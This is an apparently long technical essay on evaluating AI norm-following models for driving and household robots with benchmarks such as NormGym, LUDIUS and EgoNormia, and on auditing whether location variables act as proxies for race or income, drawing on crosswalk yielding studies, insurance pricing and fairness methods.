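Engineers can take one record of a car waiting to turn right at a red light, with no sign about turning on red, and run the model on it twice, first with the city set to San Francisco and then with it set to New York. The model should allow the turn in San Francisco and rule it out in New York.

If the output stays the same, the model may have ignored the city label, or it may have identified the real city from the camera image and used that instead. Repeating the test at a simulated intersection that could be anywhere helps show which explanation is right. If the output changes in the wrong direction, mislabeled records are a likely cause. For softer norms, the size of the change matters too. In the picture survey, 42% of people accepted talking in the library and 100% in the boardroom, so a model's estimate should be about 0.58 higher for the boardroom.

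The score should count a pair only if both answers are right. A model that always waits gets half of the individual answers right but none of the pairs, and one that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* includes a physical reasoning test built this way, in which two nearly identical videos have opposite answers to the same question. The AnyD study ran a similar test by giving the model one image with two cities' embeddings, but it measured which parts of the image the model attended to, not what the car would do.

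### Change something irrelevant

The next step is to change a variable that should not matter, such as the color of the parked cars, and check that the output stays the same. A failure suggests that the model has learned a coincidental pattern in its training data. For example, if a company recorded most of its New York drives in winter, its model might wait at red lights whenever there is snow. A model that always waits would pass this test, so passing is informative only if the model also passed the first test.

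Language models can give different answers to identical inputs, so engineers need a baseline. If 4% of answers change when they rerun the model on the same inputs, a change in 5% after they swap a variable that should be irrelevant is no cause for concern. They also need to be sure that the variable is irrelevant. The time of day rarely affects whether a driver may turn on red, but some signs apply only at certain times. Swapping neighborhoods can also reveal disparities between groups.

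*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on language models. It simulates small communities, such as the customers of a café, that share a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. The model controls a newcomer, who has to work out the norm from how others behave and from a red X that marks anyone who breaks it. For eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly, the researchers gave all the other characters an additional habit that had nothing to do with the norm. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight. The habit lowered its score on the other two, though the model never mistook the habit for the norm.

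### Hold out whole contexts

If engineers split their records at random, every city appears in both the training and the test data. A model can then do well by memorizing places, as some driving planners did with road layouts. A better test is to train on ten of eleven cities, test on the eleventh, and repeat until each city has been tested once. This estimates how the model will do when the company launches somewhere new. The estimate is based on only eleven cities, no matter how many records each one has.

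NormGym tests two kinds of new context, a new place with a familiar norm and an entirely new norm. The main score is the share of episodes in which the newcomer completes its task without any violations. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 55.3% in the layout where it had learned the norm and 51.3% in a new one. Li and colleagues also trained small neural networks from scratch, one for each norm. The better type's score fell from 12.7% to 2.0% in new layouts, so it had apparently learned the floor plan more than the norm.

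Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on 33 norms and tested it on 17 others of the same general types, which were much harder for it. With the best training method, its score on these rose from 0% to 13.7%. That is 7 of 51 episodes, three per norm, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 26%. The trained model still hardly changed its beliefs after watching other characters.

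A low score in a held-out context may reflect missing local information rather than a flaw in the model. No model could infer from other cities' records that New York City bans turns on red. Engineers should therefore test the model with and without the information it would have at launch, such as the local traffic code or a few dozen local records.

### Report the error for each context

Suppose a model is right in 95% of all test records but only 40% of those from contexts that make up 2% of the data. Its accuracy in the rest is then

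(95 − 0.02 × 40) / 0.98 = 96.1%

Overall accuracy is almost the same as accuracy in the common contexts. If the model got every answer wrong in the rare contexts, overall accuracy would fall by only another 0.8 points.

*NormAct* tested three models, which followed the unstated norm in 24.7% of trials on average. They never followed it in two of the eleven task types, returning shared objects and washing used dishes, which had 150 trials each. They still completed the stated task in more than 60% of those trials, so a test that measured only task completion would have missed the problem.

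Accuracy in a rare context is hard to estimate from a few records. Four right answers out of ten are consistent with a true accuracy from 17% to 69%. A test set should therefore contain more records from rare contexts than their share of real use. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) uses only nine norms or conflicts between norms, with 1,000 questions on each, so that researchers can compare them. With that many questions, each measured accuracy would be within about 3 percentage points of the true value. *RobotEQ* (2026), a benchmark of robot behavior in everyday scenes, has 1,442 labels for sensitivity to people's feelings and needs but only 325 for privacy, so a single average would be a poor measure of accuracy on privacy.

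Testing many contexts creates the opposite risk, that some will look bad by chance. If a model were 90% accurate in each of 50 contexts and engineers tested it on 20 records from each, there would be an 89% chance that at least one context scored 75% or lower. Engineers should retest the worst contexts on new records before they change the model.

### A household robot with stated rules

*LUDIUS* applies several of these ideas to household robots. Its six editions each cover a simulated week in a home and together contain 750 scored episodes. Language models control the robot through commands such as speaking, searching a room and handing over an object. Another model plays the residents, mostly by choosing from reactions that a language model wrote in advance.

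The edition on context-specific norms has 100 scored episodes and follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. One of the household's rules is to serve elders before children. Other editions include rules that depend on time or place. In one example, the rules ban speakers after 10 p.m. but allow the television with captions. When a resident asks for the news at 11:10 p.m., the robot should turn on the television without sound. Breaking the rule counts as a failure, and so does refusing, because a robot that did nothing would comply with almost every prohibition.

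The robot passes an episode only if it meets all of that episode's criteria. Where possible, a program checks the result directly, for example who is holding an object at the end or which command came first. When the robot's words matter, a language model compares them with a list of what the reply must and must not contain. On 50 such items, the model's verdict matched the majority of three human annotators 46 times, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

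*NormAct* and NormGym also require a model to reach its goal and follow the norm, but *LUDIUS* adds two measures that help explain failures. One is the share of episodes in which the robot aimed at an appropriate response, whether or not it succeeded. The other is the share of its commands that worked. The results for the edition on context-specific norms include:

| Model | Episodes passed | Aimed at an appropriate response | Commands that worked |
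|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 87% | 91% | 91.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 87% | 92% | 86.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% | 88% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 85% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78% | 82% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 82% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 72% | 79% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 56% | 56.5% |

With 100 episodes, the highest pass rates have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the order of the top four models could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o scored low partly because it failed to understand norms, but also because it often wrote a reply without using the command for speaking, so the residents heard nothing.

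### Reversing the rules

The designers used the 11 episodes with reversed rules, such as having the robot serve children first, to check that models use the stated rules and do not just fall back on familiar customs. This is a demanding version of the first test above because the stated rule now conflicts with the familiar custom.

They ran seven models, for a total of 77 combinations of model and episode. The analysis covers the 57 in which the model had passed under the original rules. In 56 of those, the model also passed under the reversed rules. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an elder an object with both hands when the original rule required it, and with only one hand when the reversed rule required that. The only failure occurred when Gemini 4 Argon searched its memory so often that it used up its allowance of calls.

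If the models had followed custom, they would have failed nearly all 57 combinations. The result is therefore good evidence that they follow a rule they are told, even an unusual one. It doesn't show that they could work out the rule from the setting, because the robot received the rules as text both times. The sample is also small, and it excludes every combination in which the model had already failed. GPT-4o contributed only one of the 57. *LUDIUS* acknowledges that one family's customs cannot show how models would do across households or cultures.

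### Working out the norm from the scene

Models do much worse when nobody tells them the rule. *NormAct* measures the difference by changing the hint while keeping the scene and task the same. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 24.7% of trials without a hint, 43.9% with a broad category such as traffic rules, and 63.8% with the rule itself. In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% of episodes when it had to discover the norm and 90.7% when Li and colleagues told it the norm.

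In NormGym, the models' beliefs about a norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all from watching others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once kept a wrong belief through 173 moves by other characters that contradicted it, and dropped it only after it was next penalized itself. A vehicle that learned this way would have to break local rules to discover them. Norms are also harder to infer in real communities than in NormGym, where every violation gets an immediate and visible penalty.

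*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can judge norms from first-person video. The benchmark has 1,853 questions based on 1,077 clips of everyday activities. For each clip, the model chooses the most appropriate of five next actions and the best justification, and marks every sensible action. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the model has to weigh helping against staying safe.

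On *EgoNormia*, people got both the action and the justification right 92.4% of the time. The best model scored 45% in the first version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best in a later version, scored 53.7%. The best score on a version with verified questions was 65%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

Rezaei and colleagues also ran the models without the video, a useful check on any benchmark of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 22.1%, below the 25.3% that a model could get by always giving the same answer. The questions therefore cannot be answered from their wording alone, though this is partly because the researchers had removed questions that models could answer without seeing the clip.

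The two benchmarks' results seem to conflict on why models fail. Rezaei and colleagues attribute more than 70% of errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene. In *NormAct*, a written description of the relevant objects and people raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%, although the description did not mention the norm. Giving it five general norms from NormBank raised compliance only to 24.5%. One explanation is that models see the objects but do not notice which of them matter, and the description helps by picking out the relevant ones.

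A similar benchmark, *RobotEQ*, tests models with questions about which actions are permissible in scenes from a robot's point of view, according to *AIRIS* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence in streaming video. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026) extends this work to video. A good score on such questions is encouraging but does not show that a robot would act on its judgment, so the tests in *NormAct*, NormGym and *LUDIUS* score actions.

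### When there is no single right answer

Most of these benchmarks assume that each situation has one best response. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that most real situations have several. People who reviewed EgoNormia's answers for the paper often disagreed with them, mainly because the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. For example, in a clip of somebody mowing a lawn, EgoNormia's answer was to rake up the clippings, but NoRA's annotators thought the person should keep mowing.

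NoRA instead asks models to propose actions and give reasons, then compares these with a list of reasonable actions for each clip, 3.3 on average. Two annotators who worked on the same 20 clips had an agreement score of 0.81 for the list but only 0.61 for the single action they would choose. This supports scoring against a list, but people also often give answers that are not on it. When three people each named one action for 30 clips, their average match with the annotators' actions was only 0.257, lower than that of any of the 12 models scored on the full set of clips. A low score can therefore mean that a sensible answer was missing from the list. Because the conditions were different, the comparison does not show that the models have better judgment.

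Accepting several answers can also make a test less sensitive to context. When a model marks the sensible actions in EgoNormia, its score is the number of actions that both it and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. GPT-4o scored 59.6% with the video and 55.9% without it, so it could apparently identify most of the sensible actions from their descriptions alone.

A more direct reply to the objection is to collect many people's judgments and compare the model with their spread. If p(k) is the share of people who give answer k, and q(k) is the share that the model predicts, a simple measure of error is

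distance = ½ Σₖ |p(k) − q(k)|

In the library, 42% of people said that talking is permitted. A model that predicts 45% has an error of 0.03, while one that predicts 0% has an error of 0.42. A test that used only the majority's answer would mark both as correct. The human figure is an estimate, though. With 40 raters, even a perfect model would be off by about 0.06 on average, so smaller differences between models mean little.

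Comparing averages is not enough, because averages can hide disagreement. If half the people rate an action 0 and the other half 9, the average is 4.5, the same as if everyone had given it a middling rating, but a robot that took the action would seriously offend half of them. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) goes a little further. It compares a model with students' average ratings of their own comfort and with the gap between those ratings and the students' estimates for the average student, but it does not compare the full spread of ratings.

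Free-form answers need a different kind of score. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) compares the solutions that models and people propose for 3,000 social dilemmas in Danish. Agreement was higher for some topics, such as conflicts between neighbors, so an average over all topics would again hide differences between contexts.

Predicting the spread of people's judgments does not tell a robot what to do, because the robot has to either talk or stay silent. To test actions, engineers can measure the share of people who would accept the robot's choice and compare it with the share who would accept the most acceptable action that still completes the task. They also have to decide whose judgments to collect. All of EgoNormia's annotators were from the United States, so its scores are weak evidence of whether a robot would behave acceptably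 in Seoul.

A wide spread of answers can also mean that the test has left out a context variable. If engineers asked people in San Francisco and New York whether drivers may turn right on red, without naming a city, people would seem to disagree, but splitting the answers by city would remove most of the disagreement. Engineers should try this before they conclude that a norm is contested. Where a law settles the question, the test should use the law's answer, even if many respondents get it wrong.

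## Detecting when location stands in for race or income

A norm model that never receives anyone's race or income can still treat groups differently if people already do so and the groups live in different places. The model then learns the difference in treatment as a local norm, as if drivers in one part of town were simply less polite.

### How a zone code creates a gap

Suppose drivers everywhere in a city yield to pedestrians from group X 80% of the time and to those from group Y 60% of the time. The groups could differ in race or in income. In zone A, 100 pedestrians cross the road, 90 of them from X. In zone B, another 100 cross, 20 of them from X. Drivers therefore yield at these rates:

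Zone A: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%

Zone B: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 60% = 64%

A model that imitates the drivers and receives only the zone will yield to 78% of all pedestrians in A and 64% in B. Within each zone it treats everyone alike, but most X pedestrians cross in A and most Y pedestrians cross in B:

Group X: (90 × 78% + 20 × 64%) / 110 = 75%

Group Y: (10 × 78% + 80 × 64%) / 90 = 66%

A pooled model, which doesn't receive the zone, yields to 71% of each group. Adding the zone creates a gap of about 10 points between them. It also makes the model more accurate, so a designer who only checked prediction error would keep the zone. This city has no local norm to learn, because each driver would behave the same way in either zone, so the zone helps only because it carries information about who is crossing.

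The model's gap is half the drivers' own gap of 20 points. In general,

model's gap = drivers' gap × R²

where R² is the share of the variation in group membership that lies between zones. It is 0.495 in this example. If the designer divided the city into blocks where everybody belonged to one group, R² would be 1 and the model would reproduce all 20 points. Splitting a map into smaller areas can never lower R², so a more detailed map tends to pass on more of the bias.

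The gap can also be larger than the drivers' own. If a planner yields only where the learned probability is at least 70%, it will stop for everyone in zone A and no one in zone B. It then yields to 82% of group X and 11% of group Y.

Leaving out the zone does not guarantee equal treatment either. The pooled model yields equally only because nothing else in its input reveals the group. A model with a camera could learn to respond to the pedestrians' appearance and reproduce the drivers' gap in yielding in both zones. It might also recognize the zone from the buildings, much as some driving planners memorized road layouts.

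### Staged crossings in Portland and Las Vegas

The example assumes that drivers treat groups of pedestrians differently. *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2014; journal version 2015) describes a test of this assumption in downtown Portland, Oregon. Three Black and three white men, all in their twenties, with similar builds and identical clothes, took turns crossing at the same marked crosswalk, which had no traffic lights. Each man waited at the curb until a driver stopped, and observers recorded 88 usable crossings.

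On average, 2.02 cars passed the Black men before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for the white men. The Black men waited an average of 9.79 seconds and the white men 7.40. The first driver stopped in 48.8% of the Black men's crossings and 55.6% of the white men's, but this difference was not statistically significant. With about 44 crossings per group, the true difference could lie between 14 points in favor of the Black men and 28 points against them.

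Most of the effect came from the cars behind the first one. Black pedestrians had to let two or more cars pass in 45% of crossings, compared with 22% for white pedestrians. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers may have copied the driver in front. If so, counting each passing car as a separate record will overstate the evidence about local behavior.

Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crosswalk, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than legal compliance. This makes it more relevant to norm models, because a company can look up the legal duty but would have to learn the courtesy from driving records.

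In *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017) tested a different Portland crosswalk before and after the city marked it, this time including women. At the unmarked crosswalk, a car stopped in only 60 of 319 crossings, with no clear differences between Black and white pedestrians. Drivers stopped so rarely that there was little room for a difference to appear.

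After the city added stripes, signs and a stop line, a car stopped in 396 of 409 crossings. The first driver stopped for 59% of white pedestrians and 49% of Black pedestrians, but both groups waited about the same time. The clearest result was in stopping distance, as drivers stopped behind the line for 52% of white men and 55% of white women but only 29% of Black men. The 33% figure for Black women came from a single person because the other two dropped out.

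A model that learned stopping distances from such records could stop closer to people in mostly Black neighborhoods. Engineers who checked only whether the car yielded would miss this.

The evidence from Las Vegas is more mixed. *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017) reports an experiment led by Courtney Coughenour, in which one Black and one white woman crossed at midblock crosswalks in a high-income and a low-income neighborhood. At the high-income crosswalk, at least one car drove through while the woman was in the same half of the road in 20.6% of the Black woman's crossings, compared with 2.9% of the white woman's. But drivers there yielded slightly more often to the Black woman while she waited at the curb, 55% of the time against 47%. At the low-income crosswalk, neither measure differed significantly between the two women. The percentages come from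 UNLV, where Coughenour works.

The 20.6% and 2.9% would match 7 and 1 crossings out of 34, so the main result probably depends on about eight crossings. With one woman in each group, the experiment cannot separate race from other differences between the two women.

The first driver in the nearest lane yielded 70.7% of the time in the low-income area but only 51.5% in the high-income area. A model given the neighborhood would therefore learn to yield less to pedestrians in the high-income area, so designers cannot assume that a location variable always works against the low-income one. The speed limit was 45 mph in the high-income area and 35 mph in the low-income area, which may explain much of the difference, possibly more than income does.

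### Later replications and vehicles on the road

In *Estimated Car Cost as a Predictor of Driver Yielding Behaviors for Pedestrians*, Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues (2020) observed whether drivers yielded at two Las Vegas crosswalks on similar streets, both in low-income areas. The pedestrians were a Black woman, a white woman, a Black man and a white man. Across 461 cars, drivers yielded to the white pedestrians 31.2% of the time and to the Black pedestrians 24.8% of the time.

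This difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the street, the pedestrian's gender, the value of the car and which cars met the same pedestrian. The odds of yielding to a Black pedestrian were then 1.06 times those for a white one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.80. The interval includes 1, which means no difference, but it is too wide to rule out a substantial bias in either direction. Two cars that approached during the same crossing behaved very similarly, with a correlation of 0.95, so the 461 cars from 190 crossings provide evidence closer to 190 independent observations than to 461. Battery failures and timing errors also lost some of the video, including every crossing by the Black man at one of the two streets.

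Coughenour and colleagues found that drivers of more expensive cars yielded less often, with the odds of yielding falling by about 3% for every $1,000 of the car's value. If most of a company's records from one neighborhood came from expensive cars, its model could learn those drivers' habits as the neighborhood's norm.

Observational data from Milwaukee suggest a small racial difference in how often drivers yield to pedestrians. *Exploratory Analysis of Driver Yielding at Low-Speed, Uncontrolled Crosswalks in Milwaukee, Wisconsin* covers 20 intersections, where drivers yielded on 60 of 364 occasions. According to Streetsblog's *Most Milwaukee Drivers Don't Yield to Pedestrians at Crosswalks* (2018), drivers were 2% more likely to yield to white than to Black pedestrians, and 6% more likely to yield where the speed limit was 25 mph instead of 30 mph. The pedestrians were ordinary people,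 not matched volunteers, and Milwaukee Magazine's *Why Won't Milwaukee Drivers Yield to Pedestrians?* reports the researchers' warning that something other than race could explain the difference.

This is reasonable evidence that drivers treat Black pedestrians worse at some crosswalks, but it doesn't give a figure that designers could apply to another city. The invented 20-point gap is larger than any racial difference in yielding rates in these studies. If the 10-point difference in the first car's behavior at the marked Portland crosswalk held throughout a city with the two zones above, a model given only the zone would have a gap of about 5 points. A 2-point difference would produce a gap of about 1 point.

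Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this effect in a deployed vehicle. The field experiments tested human drivers, and the tests of AnyD compared its errors across cities and maneuvers, not across groups of pedestrians. The arithmetic shows that a model could learn biased driving as a local norm, but it is unknown whether any commercial vehicle does so. A company could prevent this by requiring its cars to yield to everyone at a crosswalk, whatever local drivers do.

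### Car insurance priced by ZIP code

Location has a longer history as a proxy in car insurance. Most American states let insurers vary premiums by ZIP code, and consumer groups have argued for decades that this makes drivers in minority neighborhoods pay more. For *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas With the Same Risk* (2017), ProPublica and Consumer Reports compared premiums and average payouts in California, Illinois, Texas and Missouri. Some major insurers charged as much as 30% more in minority neighborhoods than in other areas with similar accident costs. In Illinois, 33 of the 34 companies examined charged the same safe driver at least 10% more, on average, in minority neighborhoods.

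Insurers reply that they do not collect information about race and that they base prices on risk. They argue that someone who has never had an accident is still more likely to have one in an area where accidents are common.

The point about not collecting race is weak, because the model in the two-zone example has no information about race either. The point about risk is much stronger, because heavy traffic and theft raise the cost of claims and vary between neighborhoods. ProPublica tried to account for this by comparing areas with similar payouts, but those payouts were averages over the whole industry. A company whose own customers cost more than average in a particular ZIP code could still have a legitimate reason for its price. Settling the question would require each company's own claims data.

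A model that learns to yield is harder to defend than an insurer's model. Insurers predict what a customer will cost them, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the customer. The yielding model predicts how other drivers treat a pedestrian, so if those drivers are biased, a more accurate prediction copies their bias more closely. A designer can still defend a difference that comes from speed limits or road layout, but not by citing how well the model predicts drivers' behavior.

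### Association and influence

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define a proxy in a way that designers can compute. A part of a model, such as an input or an intermediate calculation, counts as a proxy in use only if it is strongly associated with the protected trait and influences the output. The second condition is needed because someone's race may be inferable from a model's inputs even if the model doesn't use that information.

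For a part V and a group G, the measure of association is

association = 1 − [H(V | G) + H(G | V)] / H(V, G)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(V | G) is how uncertain V remains once the group is known, and H(G | V) is the reverse. H(V, G) is the total uncertainty about the pair. The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

The method measures influence by replacing a random person's value of V with another random person's and leaving everything else unchanged. Influence is the probability that this replacement changes the output.

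In the two-zone example, the association between zone and group is 0.25. Replacing one pedestrian's zone with another's changes the zone half the time. If the model compares the yielding rate with the same random number before and after the replacement, its decision differs in 14% of the cases where the zone changes, so the influence is 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07. The planner with the 70% cutoff has the same association but an influence of 0.5, because its decision changes whenever the zone does. The pooled model has an influence of 0.

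The auditor chooses the limits that determine whether 0.25 and 0.07 are too high. The zone counts as a proxy if the limits are 0.2 for association and 0.05 for influence, but not if the limit for association is 0.3. Even when a part exceeds both limits, Datta and colleagues leave it to people to decide whether its use is acceptable.

Association has to be measured in both directions because a zone can predict the group without the model using that information. Datta and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends by ZIP code. It approves applicants from one mostly white and one mostly Black ZIP code and refuses those from another of each kind. ZIP code predicts race here, but knowing whether an applicant was approved reveals nothing about their race. A test that only checked whether an input predicts race would still flag the bank, along with almost any model that has many inputs.

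Another bank in the paper approves people from the white ZIP codes and, to disguise this, also approves people who show little interest in a loan. The approvals are no longer associated with race, so an auditor who saw only the outcomes would miss the discrimination. An auditor who looked inside the model would find a calculation that separates the white ZIP codes from the Black ones and affects the decision. A vehicle could have a similar problem by accident if it yielded less in zone B during the day and more at night, when few people were crossing.

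The measured association depends heavily on which part the auditor tests. Suppose the city has 40 equal neighborhoods, half with the makeup of zone A and half with that of zone B. The association between the neighborhood code and the group is only 0.07, because a pedestrian's group is little help in predicting which of the 40 neighborhoods they are in. But if the model sorts the neighborhoods into a polite half and a less polite half, that intermediate calculation has an association of 0.25 with the group, which an auditor who tested only the code would miss.

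Datta and colleagues wrote their algorithm for models that can be expressed as short programs, such as decision trees and logistic regression. It checks the intermediate calculations one at a time, and they acknowledge that many weak proxies could have a large combined influence without any one exceeding the limits. This is a serious limitation for a model like AnyD, which spreads its information about a city over 512 numbers. An auditor of such a model could test the final yielding probability as well as the individual parts.

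### Separating proxies from legitimate explanations

A strong association doesn't tell an auditor whether a difference has a good explanation. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, approach this with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. They label some of the variables that the protected trait affects:

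- A resolving variable depends on the trait in a way that people accept as nondiscriminatory.
- A proxy also depends on the trait, but should not affect the decision.

A standard example of a resolving variable is department choice in admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, but women had applied to more competitive departments. Adjusted for department, the acceptance rate was slightly higher for women. Anyone who accepts department choice as resolving will conclude that it explains the overall gap, but someone who thinks the university discouraged women from applying to the less competitive departments might not accept it as resolving.

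For a proxy, the test is whether setting it to a different value would change the decision:

P(yield | do(zone = A)) = P(yield | do(zone = B))

The word "do" means that someone sets the zone rather than just observing it. The model fails because the two sides are 78% and 64%. The human drivers would pass, since moving a pedestrian from B to A does not change how they treat that person. The model has therefore learned an effect of the zone that is absent from the drivers' behavior, although the drivers still discriminate directly.

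Engineers can run this test by swapping the zone label, as they would swap the city. If the camera image also shows the zone, they have to change the street scene too.

A second city shows why resolving variables matter. Drivers there treat X and Y alike, but yield to 80% of pedestrians where the limit is 25 mph and 60% where it is 30 mph. The 25 mph streets account for 90% of crossings in zone A and 20% in zone B, and within each zone these shares are the same for both groups. Drivers therefore yield to 78% of pedestrians in A and 64% in B, as in the first city, but here the speed limit explains the whole gap that group membership explained there.

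A model given only the zone will behave identically in the two cities. If the designer replaces the zone with the speed limit in the second city, the overall rates are still 75% for X and 66% for Y, because X pedestrians cross more often on slower streets. The speed limit now accounts for the whole gap. Under Kilbertus and colleagues' approach, the auditor has to decide whether the speed limit is a resolving variable. It seems reasonable for cars to stop more readily on slower streets. But if the city gave mostly-X neighborhoods the lower limits for no good reason, the model would pass on the effects of that decision.

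Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even when everybody agrees on the resolving variables, data on traits, features and outcomes cannot generally show whether the best predictor discriminates in an unresolved way, because different causal graphs can produce the same data. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that this limits the method in practice, since auditors rarely have a causal graph they know is valid. For a vehicle, part of the graph is well understood: a city sets a speed limit and drivers respond to it. The reasons different people live on different streets are much harder to represent.

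### Comparing people under the same conditions

A simpler check is to compare the groups within each level of a legitimate variable, as the Berkeley analysis did with departments and ProPublica did with areas of similar risk. In the second city, the auditor would compare X and Y pedestrians on streets with the same speed limit. Human drivers treat both groups the same on 25 mph streets, but the model that receives only the zone yields to 77% of X and 69% of Y there. The model that receives the speed limit yields to 80% of each, so the check distinguishes the two models even though their overall gaps are the same.

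Suppose both zones in the first city have the same mix of streets and both groups use them equally. The model's 10-point gap then remains at every speed limit, so differences in speed limit can't explain it.

The result depends on which variable the auditor holds constant. If the auditor compares people within the same zone, a model whose only input is the zone always passes, because it treats everyone there alike. A company therefore can't use this result to show that its model treats different neighborhoods equally. The variable held constant needs to be one that has its own effect on yielding, such as the speed limit, the width of the road or whether there is a marked crosswalk.

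Adding more variables makes the groups easier to compare but leaves fewer crossings in each comparison, so an apparent gap of zero may reflect a lack of data.

### Auditing without group labels

Most of these checks require the auditor to know each person's group. Datta and colleagues assume that the validation data include it, but companies rarely record the race or income of the pedestrians their cars encounter. An auditor can substitute census data, which give the racial makeup and typical income of small areas. The several ways to do this can give very different answers.

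The crudest is to assign everybody to the largest group in their zone, so that all pedestrians in A count as X and all those in B as Y. The estimated gap is then 78 − 64 = 14 points. Another method counts each pedestrian in zone A as 0.9 of an X and 0.1 of a Y, and each one in B as 0.2 and 0.8. This gives 75% and 66%, a gap of 10 points. A third assumes that each group has one yielding rate across the whole city and solves for the two rates that fit both zones:

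0.9x + 0.1y = 78% and 0.2x + 0.8y = 64%

The solution is x = 80% and y = 60%, a gap of 20 points. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimated gap | Drivers' true gap | Model's true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign everyone to the zone's largest group | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| Weight each person by the zone's makeup | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Solve for one rate per group | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Each method gives the same estimate for the drivers and the model, because both yield at the same rate in each zone. Weighting gives the correct gap for the model, which treats everyone in a zone alike, but only half the true gap for the drivers. Solving for one rate per group gives the correct gap for the drivers but twice the true gap for the model. An auditor therefore needs to know something about how the decisions are made before choosing a method. Neither method would be correct for a model that responds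 to both the zone and a pedestrian's appearance.

Even the right method can give the wrong gap, because census data count residents and not pedestrians. Suppose the census puts X at 20% of zone B's residents, but half the people who cross there are from X because many of them commute to offices in B. Drivers yield to 70% of pedestrians in B, and the model learns this rate. Weighting by the census figures gives a gap of 6 points, but the true gap is 4. Census weighting could equally understate the gap, and the error probably varies with the time of day. Counts of pedestrians on a few representative streets would help more than a more detailed census map.

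Estimates for small areas are also uncertain, and they can be years out of date in a neighborhood that is changing quickly. Income is even harder to estimate, because few residents may earn close to the neighborhood's median. An auditor who assigns everyone the median cannot tell whether a car treats poor people differently from their richer neighbors.

A robotaxi or delivery company knows its customers' names, which gives an auditor more to work with. Auditors in lending and health care often combine surnames with addresses, using Bayes' rule:

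P(group | surname, zone) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(zone | group)

For example, if 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group X, someone with that surname who lives in zone A has about a 76% probability of belonging to X, since 82% of group X but only 11% of group Y live in A. This calculation assumes that the surname gives no further information about the zone once the group is known. It also uses location, the variable under suspicion, to guess the group. The auditor will therefore mistake most X customers in zone B for Y customers and count their experience toward the wrong group.

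Staged crossings avoid these guesses, since the auditor knows who the pedestrians are. However, repeating the Portland experiment with robotaxis at one crosswalk would not detect the effect, because a model that uses only the zone would treat the Black and white volunteers there equally. The auditor would have to compare similar crosswalks in different neighborhoods. About 160 crossings in each zone would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 78% and 64%. The audit should spread these crossings over many crosswalks, because two streets can differ in ways unrelated to their residents.

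### When race or religion is an open input

Some norm datasets include group traits explicitly. NormBank, for example, lists race and religion among the attributes that can change whether a behavior is acceptable. Engineers can swap the values of these inputs, as they would swap the city, to see how the model uses them. They would find nothing this way in the two-zone example, because that model has no input for the group.

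A test can show that an open input changes the output without showing whether the change is justified. A household robot might offer every guest a drink during the day except those fasting for Ramadan, which respects their religion. If the same robot watched some guests more closely because of their religion, it would be acting on a stereotype. The same test would detect both differences, and somebody would have to judge them separately.

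The robot must also find out a guest's religion. If the guest mentions it, the robot can apply the norm directly. If the robot guesses it from the neighborhood, it is again using location as a proxy, even though its data include religion explicitly.

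## Deciding what to do with a variable that acts as a proxy

If an audit finds that a location variable acts as a proxy, designers have to decide what to do with it. A car with no location variables couldn't tell that New York City bans right turns on red, but one that keeps them all could learn that drivers in one part of town make pedestrians wait. The same variable can carry both kinds of information, since a city code identifies the traffic law and also reflects how courteous drivers are to local residents.

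Designers can avoid part of this problem by deciding separately for each norm whether the variable may affect it. For example, a model could use the city to set the penalty for turning on red, because a statute creates that difference, but not to decide when to yield. Separating norms this way is easy in a behavior profile or in a cost function that adds up separate penalties. It is much harder in a model like AnyD, where the city rescales the image features and so can affect every decision. The choice is also hard for norms like courtesy to pedestrians, where a local difference could be a real custom, a bias or both.

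### Replacing the place name with the reasons for the difference

The remedy that keeps the most useful information is to replace a place's name with the facts that justify treating that place differently, such as the speed limit, crosswalk markings and school hours. This follows from the earlier test that designers should know why a context variable has its effect.

In the invented city where drivers yield less often to group Y, most pedestrians in zone A are from group X and most in zone B are from group Y. A model that receives only the zone yields to 78% of pedestrians in zone A and 64% in zone B, so it yields to group X 9.9 percentage points more often than to group Y. If both zones have the same mix of streets, a model that receives the speed limit instead of the zone will yield to 71% of pedestrians in each zone, and the gap between the groups disappears.

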